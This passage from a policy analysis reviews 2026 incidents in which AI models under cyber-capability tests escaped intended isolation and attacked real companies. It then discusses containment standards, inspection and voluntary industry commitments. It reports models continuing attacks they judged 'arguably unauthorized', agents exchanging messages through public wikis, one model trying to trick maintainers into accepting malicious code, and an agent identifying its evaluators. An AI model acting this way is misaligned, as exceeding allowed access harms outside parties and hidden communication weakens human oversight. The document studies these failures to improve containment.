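| Date of disclosure | 21 July | 30 July; the January case later | 5 August | 18 September |
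| Purpose of test | Measure hacking ability | Measure hacking ability | Measure hacking ability | Measure hacking ability |
| Containment meant to hold | Sandbox with one limited link to the outside | Test machines with no internet access | Test machines with no internet access | Test machines with no internet access |
| Kind of failure | Boundary weaker than believed; slow response to warnings | Connection left open; slow detection | Connection left open | Connection left open |
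| Who was harmed | Hugging Face, other account holders, OpenAI itself | Companies in four incidents, plus systems that ran the package | One unnamed company | Three unnamed companies |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | Not clear | Probably Irregular, which says the affected developers heard in late July |
| What changed | Training pause, stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring, pause rule | Test pause, live blocking, rules for outside testers | Promised a retrospective | Changes at Irregular |

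A misconfiguration is the easier problem to fix. Before each test, someone has to make sure that the machine cannot reach the internet and that the developer and the testing firm agree on what "isolated" means. Apparently they did not agree, since a source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not been fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Irregular's mistakes affected all four developers, including OpenAI, which disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test.

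In Anthropic's tests, the main remaining barrier was a sentence telling the model that it had no internet access. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, quoted by SiliconANGLE on the Meta incident, objected that "instruction is not containment." Anthropic's statement may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model what it must not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings that may be false.

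OpenAI's failure is harder to prevent with a checklist, because its package server was set up as intended and had flaws that nobody at the company knew about. But agents had already taken control of that server once, and OpenAI resumed testing within two days of taking it offline. By then the company had good reason to expect further flaws, even if it could not have known where they were, so it would be too generous to call the server a working barrier that only an extraordinary model could defeat.

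A later case fits neither description. Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had deliberately given them internet access, so there was no barrier to fail. The institute found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code. The institute says the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no resulting harm.

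In both main kinds of failure, models tended to stray from tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's agents were stuck on problems that no model had solved. Two of Anthropic's models went looking for real companies after they failed to reach their fictional targets, and the model in the January incident broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Persistence makes a model useful for long jobs, so developers have trained for it. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

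Nobody monitored the tests closely enough while they ran, either. OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitoring tools but used them mostly elsewhere. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterwards. Giving these tests less monitoring was a strange choice, since they were risky by design.

A developer could not have relied on a model to stop itself, because the models differed in how they behaved once they had reason to think a target was real. Gemini reportedly stopped, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join in, but one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued.

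### Did anyone have to disclose?

None of the four companies said that a law required it to tell the public, and probably no law did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers report certain safety incidents to the state, but it defines them mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports are confidential. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to officials, but not to publish anything. Data breach laws mostly put the duty to notify on whoever held the data, which here means the victims. The companies may still have had to report to some authority.

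OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose its role. Hugging Face had made the attack public and gone to the police, so there was a real chance that investigators would trace it to OpenAI. But OpenAI named itself a day after making the connection, before anyone had publicly accused it. Anthropic was under no such pressure, because its victims either had not noticed the attacks or had not traced them to it. It could have fixed the problem quietly. Meta's confirmation came with a news report, and Google's came after a newspaper had asked.

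Most of these disclosures seem to trace back to Hugging Face's security team, which detected the intrusion. That led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says the relevant developers heard in late July, so Google probably learned of its own May incidents because of Anthropic's search. If the agents had targeted a less watchful company, the incidents at the other companies might have stayed unknown for much longer.

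The record on self-policing is mixed. The companies' own safeguards failed, and their alarms either did not go off or did not stop the tests. But nearly everything known about why this happened comes from the companies. Anthropic reported attacks that the victims had missed, released the Mythos 5 transcript, and retracted a conclusion that had made it look good. OpenAI published the advice of 27 June, which makes it look bad. Both also brought in METR for an outside investigation.

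The weakness is that each company decided for itself what was worth disclosing. Google said it stayed silent because its model had done no harm and had stopped when it found that the targets were real. Anthropic's third incident was broadly similar, and its model also stopped, but Anthropic published it. The same firm ran both companies' tests, yet the public learned of one incident in July and the other in September.

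OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete as well. In September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. They and a colleague had already found agents using public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents, along with failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Willison suspected that many of these agents were the same ones. Outsiders could find these cases because the agents had left traces on public websites. They could not have found Anthropic's January incident that way because the evidence was in the company's own records.

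## What does containing a cyber-capable model require, and can an outsider check it?

A developer's promise to run its models in "secure sandboxes", with no further detail, is too vague for anyone to show that the developer broke it. The scientists' phrase, "high-assurance containment", is stronger but just as hard to check until someone specifies what the model must be unable to reach and how anyone could verify that.

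### What a checkable promise would contain

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a sandbox as an experiment with a boundary around it and divides it into eight parts: the system under test, its surroundings, the boundary, the inputs the tester controls, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the evidence kept afterwards, and the risk that remains. The paper is mainly about robots and industrial machinery, but the scheme also suits hacking tests.

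A developer would first have to define the containment boundary by listing the machines inside it and every connection that crosses it, including those that exist for convenience, such as remote logins and backup links. It would also have to say which models the promise covers, and companies set different thresholds for this. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists them. Meta's lowest threshold is an automated break-in to a corporate-scale network that follows best practice. Amazon's concerns how much a model helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit new flaws. A model could meet one threshold and not the other, and the Forum concedes there is little agreement on what "best practice" means.

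Each part of the boundary then needs evidence, such as a dated record of someone trying each connection, to show what the machines do. A network diagram shows only what the engineers intended. The record must also identify the setup tested. Singh and colleagues point out that a complete log of the forces in a robot's grip may prove nothing about safety if the calibration file is missing. Similarly, a clean traffic log is weak evidence if nobody knows which firewall rules were in force that day.

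Monitoring has to run during the test, with the logs stored where the model cannot alter them. A stopping procedure has to specify who can halt a test, on what signal and how fast. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a good example because an inspector could check it by comparing the time of an alert with the time of the pause. A stopping rule can also cover a whole programme of work. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* reported that, after early tests of its Astra model, OpenAI suspended internal development that lacked newly required security controls.

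Finally, the developer should state the remaining risk. A company that admits which routes it has not checked gives an inspector somewhere to start.

### The weakest link

Singh and colleagues propose judging such promises by the rule that a claim is only as well supported as the weakest piece of evidence it depends on.

Suppose a developer claims that a model under test cannot reach the internet. The test machine has four possible routes out: the ordinary network connection, a server for software packages, shared storage, and the testing firm's maintenance link. Engineers tried the first three last night and are 99% sure that each is closed. The testing firm emailed that the maintenance link was off, but nobody tried it, and the developer is only 50% sure it is off.

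The claim is true only if all four routes are closed, so the developer can be at most 50% sure of it, and possibly only 47%. Averaging the four figures would wrongly give 87%. A week's work on the ordinary network connection might raise confidence that it is closed to 99.9%, but the developer could still be at most 50% sure of the whole claim. Ten minutes spent trying the maintenance link might raise confidence that it is closed to 99%, and the developer could then be at least 96% sure of the whole claim.

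The rule applies only to parts that all have to hold, not to safeguards that back each other up. For example, a live monitor could catch a model leaving through the maintenance link, so two things would have to fail before anyone got hurt. But the monitor can do this only if it covers that link, and people rarely monitor a link they believe is off.

In several of the summer's incidents, machines that the developers believed were isolated were online. Specialists make such mistakes too. Engineers at Britain's AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy of their own research platform, and found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an attacker impersonate other users.

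### How capable the models are now

How strong the boundary has to be depends on the model inside it, and the published evidence on that has changed since October. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help.

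In April, the best result was on an easier range, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company and includes a planted way in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours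 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the products that customers use. No security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. The agents had no internet access.

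The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the models could hide from alert defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits in another set of tests, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the lower three categories.

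The institute says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the designers of Zero Energy had planned for the likely attacks, but the models still found routes in that nobody had put there. This is worrying for containment because a sandbox with a filtered connection is also a network that specialists designed to resist attack. The evidence is only suggestive, since the institute did not test whether the models could leave a sandbox, but its own setup error shows that the people running a test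 can be wrong about what a model can reach. A poor score on the range is not reassuring either, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and still took part in the tests that ended in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Three levels of isolation

| Level | What it prevents | What work it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full airgapping | Attacks on outsiders over a network, even through flaws nobody knew about | Tests on live websites, downloads during a test, service to remote customers | Copying in all software beforehand, running the model on site, slower work |
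| Limited and filtered connection | Traffic to anything off an approved list, as long as the filter holds | Free browsing, and tasks whose needs nobody foresaw | Maintaining the list, live monitoring, repeated checks of the filter |
| Open internet access | Nothing by itself; safety depends on the model's behaviour and on monitoring | Nothing | Little for the tester, but strangers bear the risk |

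Full airgapping is difficult because a frontier model runs on racks of specialised chips in a data centre, and an outside testing firm normally reaches it over a network. To remove that link, the developer would have to give the firm the model's weights (the closely guarded numbers that make up the trained model) or host the firm's simulated network in its own building. The scientists' definition, disconnecting from the internet, is less strict and would allow a private line between the model and the test network. That seems a sensible compromise, since an inspector can check one private line much more easily than a general internet connection.

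The usual argument for giving agents open internet access during tests is realism. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute connected its agents to the internet in July to give them the tools a real attacker would have. After some of them acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the end of September it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and it could resume most of its work. The pause and the changes were a real but bearable burden. Zero Energy then showed that a test without internet access could still be very informative.

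### A model for sale cannot stay offline

Airgapping is a reasonable default for tests because the developer decides what goes into the test environment and can copy it in beforehand. But an online service has to accept customers' requests over the internet, so a developer cannot airgap a model while offering it as one.

A developer could withhold tools such as web browsing and let the model return only text, but a customer can pass that text to tools the developer does not control. Developers therefore rely on other safeguards. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users. These measures make misuse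 harder, but about one in twelve of the test requests still got through, and high assurance normally means much stronger protection than that.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* asks organisations that develop or deploy cyber-capable models to airgap them "initially", which can be read in two ways. On a lenient reading, a developer keeps each new model offline during development and testing, then connects it once it has evidence that other safeguards work. OpenAI could do this and still sell Astra. On a strict reading, models stay offline until the proposed international body has published standards for connected models, and Astra would have to stay off the market until then.

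The lenient reading is more plausible, since the scientists do not ask for a halt to sales. It also gives developers a lot of discretion, because nobody has to approve the decision to connect a model. A company could cite customer demand as its reason and say it had followed the recommendation. An inspector could check whether a company airgapped its tests, but would have few criteria for judging a commercial release.

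### Defenders and open models

One objection to airgapping is that it handicaps the people who protect computer systems, who need the same skill at finding flaws as attackers do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon had warned in September that defenders already cannot use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

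Much of this work does not need the internet, though, so the objection is a weak argument against offline testing. A model can look for flaws in source code on a disconnected machine, or attack a copy of a company's network. Guarding a live network requires a connection to that network, but not necessarily to anything else. The objection is strongest for responding to an attack in progress, when a model may need fresh information and has only minutes to act. That is a good argument against a permanent ban on connected models, but a default would still allow an exception, which defenders could reasonably request.

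Another objection concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once copies are on thousands of computers, nobody can recall them or make their owners disconnect. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a comparison in which two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

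Airgapping will not stop these attackers, but the scientists were mainly addressing the danger that a developer's own test breaks into someone else's systems with no attacker involved. Containment also matters most when a model is new and nobody outside the company has a comparable one. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. Defenders could use those months to fix flaws. However, the AI Security Institute cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in ability that closed models made this year.

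The case for offline testing is also stronger for companies that publish their models' weights. They have to find problems before release, whereas a company that sells access can tighten its safeguards afterward.

### What an inspector could check

An outsider can check whether a company's promise specifies a boundary, the evidence for it and a stopping rule. They can also use an ordinary account to test whether the released model refuses what the company says it refuses, and search public websites for stray agents, as researchers did with the wikis. But an outsider can't distinguish a well-contained test from an escape that left no public traces.

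Checking the boundary itself requires access to the company's systems. An inspector would need to try the connections during a test, compare the firewall rules with the logs, and pick past alerts at random to see how quickly staff responded. They would also need some assurance that the company had shown them every relevant machine and record. Even a willing company can overlook records, as Anthropic did when its first search for incidents missed a set of its own.

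Airgapping makes the inspector's job much easier. Checking that a machine has no outside link takes time, but it doesn't require the inspector to judge how capable the model is. If the model has a filtered connection, the inspector has to judge whether the filter has an undiscovered flaw, and the model may be better than the inspector at finding such flaws.

Testing a model with its safeguards off also depends on the developer's cooperation. The AI Security Institute could run Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra before release because OpenAI gave it access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to demand models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. Inspectors will also need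 an agreed standard to check against. The day before the scientists' letter, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with the companies on best practice, which could later feed into formal standards. The institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

For now, nobody can establish the upper limit of what a model can do, not even an inspector with full access. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success on a task proves the model has at least that much ability, but failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. The AI Security Institute says this may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. An inspector therefore cannot safely certify that a model near the threshold is too weak to need containment.

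Nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave outside the test. In April, the AI Security Institute described an agent in one of its sandboxes that worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. A model that can tell where it is might behave well in an inspection and differently elsewhere, so an inspector who sees good behavior still needs to check the connections.

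## What had the companies promised, and how had earlier promises fared?

On 29 September 2026, two weeks before the scientists published their letter, six companies promised to adopt controls that would keep their models from hacking other people's systems. They did not promise to airgap anything, or to tell the public when a control fails. The same companies had made more specific promises in 2023 and 2024. They kept many, especially those that only required publishing something, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened promises that could have forced them to stop work.

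### The Accord, layer by layer

The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI.

The Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the text. The signatories first state their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then set out four layers of controls.

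Only the first layer is about what the models do. Companies are to "implement robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the closest the Accord comes to promising containment, and it is broad enough to cover every break-in of the summer. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the testers intended the model to hack something, but not a real company.

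The companies promise controls, which can fail. If a model breaks into a hospital's systems, its developer can say that it had robust controls but they failed this time. The Accord doesn't define "robust", so a sandbox with a single package server, like the one OpenAI had in July, might qualify.

The phrase "during training and deployment" also omits testing. Developers usually test a model's hacking ability between the two, and most of the summer's break-ins happened during such tests. A company acting in good faith would surely take the phrase to include testing, but the omission is still strange in a document that followed those incidents.

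The other three layers check the first. An internal team makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that any problems are fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both, and from the people who run the controls. Banks use a similar arrangement, in which risk managers check the traders and auditors check the risk managers.

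This is a sensible design, but its value depends on what "intended" means, and each company decides that for itself. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer's controls work as intended even if they are poorly designed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

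Press accounts differ on how firm the Accord's wording is. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies "should" establish the four layers, whereas the Free Press Journal reports that the document "mandates" them. "Should" is the better description because the Accord is voluntary.

None of the four layers covers protecting model weights from theft, which most of these companies had promised to do in 2023. The layers also do not require a company to tell its victims, the government or the public about an incident, because reports go only to the board. Google's seven weeks of public silence about its May break-ins would probably have complied with the Accord.

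The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Mascellino, they committed to the measures whether or not that happens.

### What follows a breach

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said the government would catch people who use the models for harm, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive claims about safeguards.

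Trump also justified relying on the companies by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He was partly right, since few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model well. But many of the summer's failures were open network connections, which an ordinary network engineer could have found.

The signatories did not present the Accord as sufficient. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start", and Basu reported that Amodei used the same words. The White House adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought that it left other questions about governing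 frontier AI unanswered.

One early complaint was that the Accord named no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing. It had no deadlines either. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed some with the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

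- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The deadlines are an improvement because they provide a definite test, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the commitments remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the "minimum internal standards" can differ between companies. The companies also only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

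In mid-October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This is more forceful than anything in the Accord, but weaker than a law that sets a deadline and a fine, because a company cannot tell in advance what penalty it would face for not reporting.

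Companies also face legal risks unrelated to the Accord. Duball describes a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident that alleges OpenAI breached California's computer fraud law. The claim depends on that law, so the plaintiffs would have had it even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, xAI and Nvidia published theirs later.

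The companies' basic promise is to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 version has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

These frameworks commit companies to running the kind of tests that went wrong this summer, but the 2025 versions contain much less about where to run them. Those versions deal mainly with customers who might misuse a released model and thieves who might steal its weights. A company could follow its framework and still test a model on a machine that someone had left connected to the internet.

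The companies do most of the checking themselves. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic has a similar structure and, since February 2026, provides for outside review of some of its risk reports. Both companies later brought in embedded assessors.

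Internal checks work only if executives act on what they find. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary of the emails the newspaper saw, executives had wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

The frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. If it violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves much of the substance to the company, but a developer that wrote "we test cyber-capable models only on disconnected machines"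 into its framework would take a legal risk by testing them on connected ones.

One drawback of the arrangement is that a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. The penalty is also small. Basu writes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. The embarrassment of losing such a case might matter more. Much also depends on how the state applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

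In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project tried to use the law against OpenAI, accusing it of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It is hard to say who was right, which is itself a problem because OpenAI both wrote the wording and was the first to interpret it.

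Two other promises from August 2026 add less. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter on cyber defence, but such a letter creates no enforceable duty, and helping others defend their networks is different from containing one's own models. The White House also completed its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that month, but kept it confidential. In September, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A secret promise may still influence what a company does, but the public cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

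| Promise | Does it bind the company on containment? | Who checks? | Who can change it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | In general terms: controls to stop models from hacking in unintended ways | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | The signatories, or Congress by passing a law | No formal penalty |
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly indirectly, through security measures that grow stricter with a model's ability | Company staff and the board, with some outside review | The company, which has to publish its reasons in California | Up to $1 million per violation, if California's attorney general acts |
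| White House review framework | Not public as of September | The government, through early access to models | The administration and the companies | Participation is voluntary |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Accord was the second set of safety promises that American AI companies had made at the White House. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to commitments under President Biden, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) records. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Of the six companies that signed the Accord, only xAI had not signed in 2023. Amazon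 and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord.

The companies' eight commitments included testing their models before release, with help from outside experts, and checking for hacking ability. The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. The promise to protect weights reflected a particular worry about theft. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that this commitment treats weights as especially important and names insiders as one threat.

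The companies also committed to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", according to the text reproduced by SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy. This is more specific than anything in the Accord, since anyone can see whether a report exists.

Cybersecurity had been on the agenda from the start. After President Biden's officials met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, the companies asked for another meeting on cyber threats, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). But at the time people worried mainly about attackers stealing or using a model, and few were planning for a model that would break into another company while taking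 a test.

The Biden administration had no clear way to enforce the commitments. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to use every lever the government had, but added that "we do need legislation." The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Congress has not passed any such regulation in the three years since.

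In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. All six signatories of the Accord eventually signed the commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

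In this 2024 promise, the companies said when they would stop. It was the strongest of their joint promises, because a company that kept it might have to give up a product. The 2026 Accord includes no similar promise, and in it the companies said only that they would fix any issues.

### How well did the companies keep them?

The most direct study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on it, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%.

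The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned a point. It might have had excellent security and had good reasons not to publish the details, so the study is better evidence about openness than about security.

The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework at all. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. xAI's was only a draft, and it applied to models that xAI was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date, and released one in August 2025.

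*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest scorer could have improved by adopting practices that other companies already used. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the level of ability at which they would pause development, although they had promised in Seoul to say at what point a risk would become intolerable.

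These low scores could reflect an immature science as well as reluctant companies. Standards from aviation or nuclear power depend on engineers being able to estimate how often a part will fail, and nobody can do that for a frontier model yet. But the immature science does not excuse everything, because a company does not need failure statistics to decide who can stop a test.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, grades companies more broadly. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts judges each company on public information and the company's answers to a survey. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

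| Company | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D- |

No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. These grades date from before this year's incidents came to light, and the institute has since issued a Summer 2026 edition.

The index is useful for comparing companies, but its grades reflect experts' judgments of how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and did all of it could still get a D. The institute's own position may also influence which indicators it chooses. Even so, the leading companies rank in a similar order in all three assessments, with Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, and both still had serious containment failures in 2026. Their higher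 scores partly reflect how much they disclose. Disclosure has some value, because the public knows more about their failures than about Meta's, but it did not close the open connections.

### Promises that companies loosened or delayed

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop, and later withdrew it. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures failed to keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

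That argument is reasonable and may even be right, since the world could end up less safe if the most careful developer stops and the others do not. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop matters only when the company would lose something by stopping. In place of that promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and safety goals. These are easier for outsiders to read than a threshold buried in a policy, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

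OpenAI's April 2025 framework added a different kind of exception. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions do limit the exception, but a competitor's carelessness can now weaken OpenAI's promise in the situation where the public would most want it to hold.

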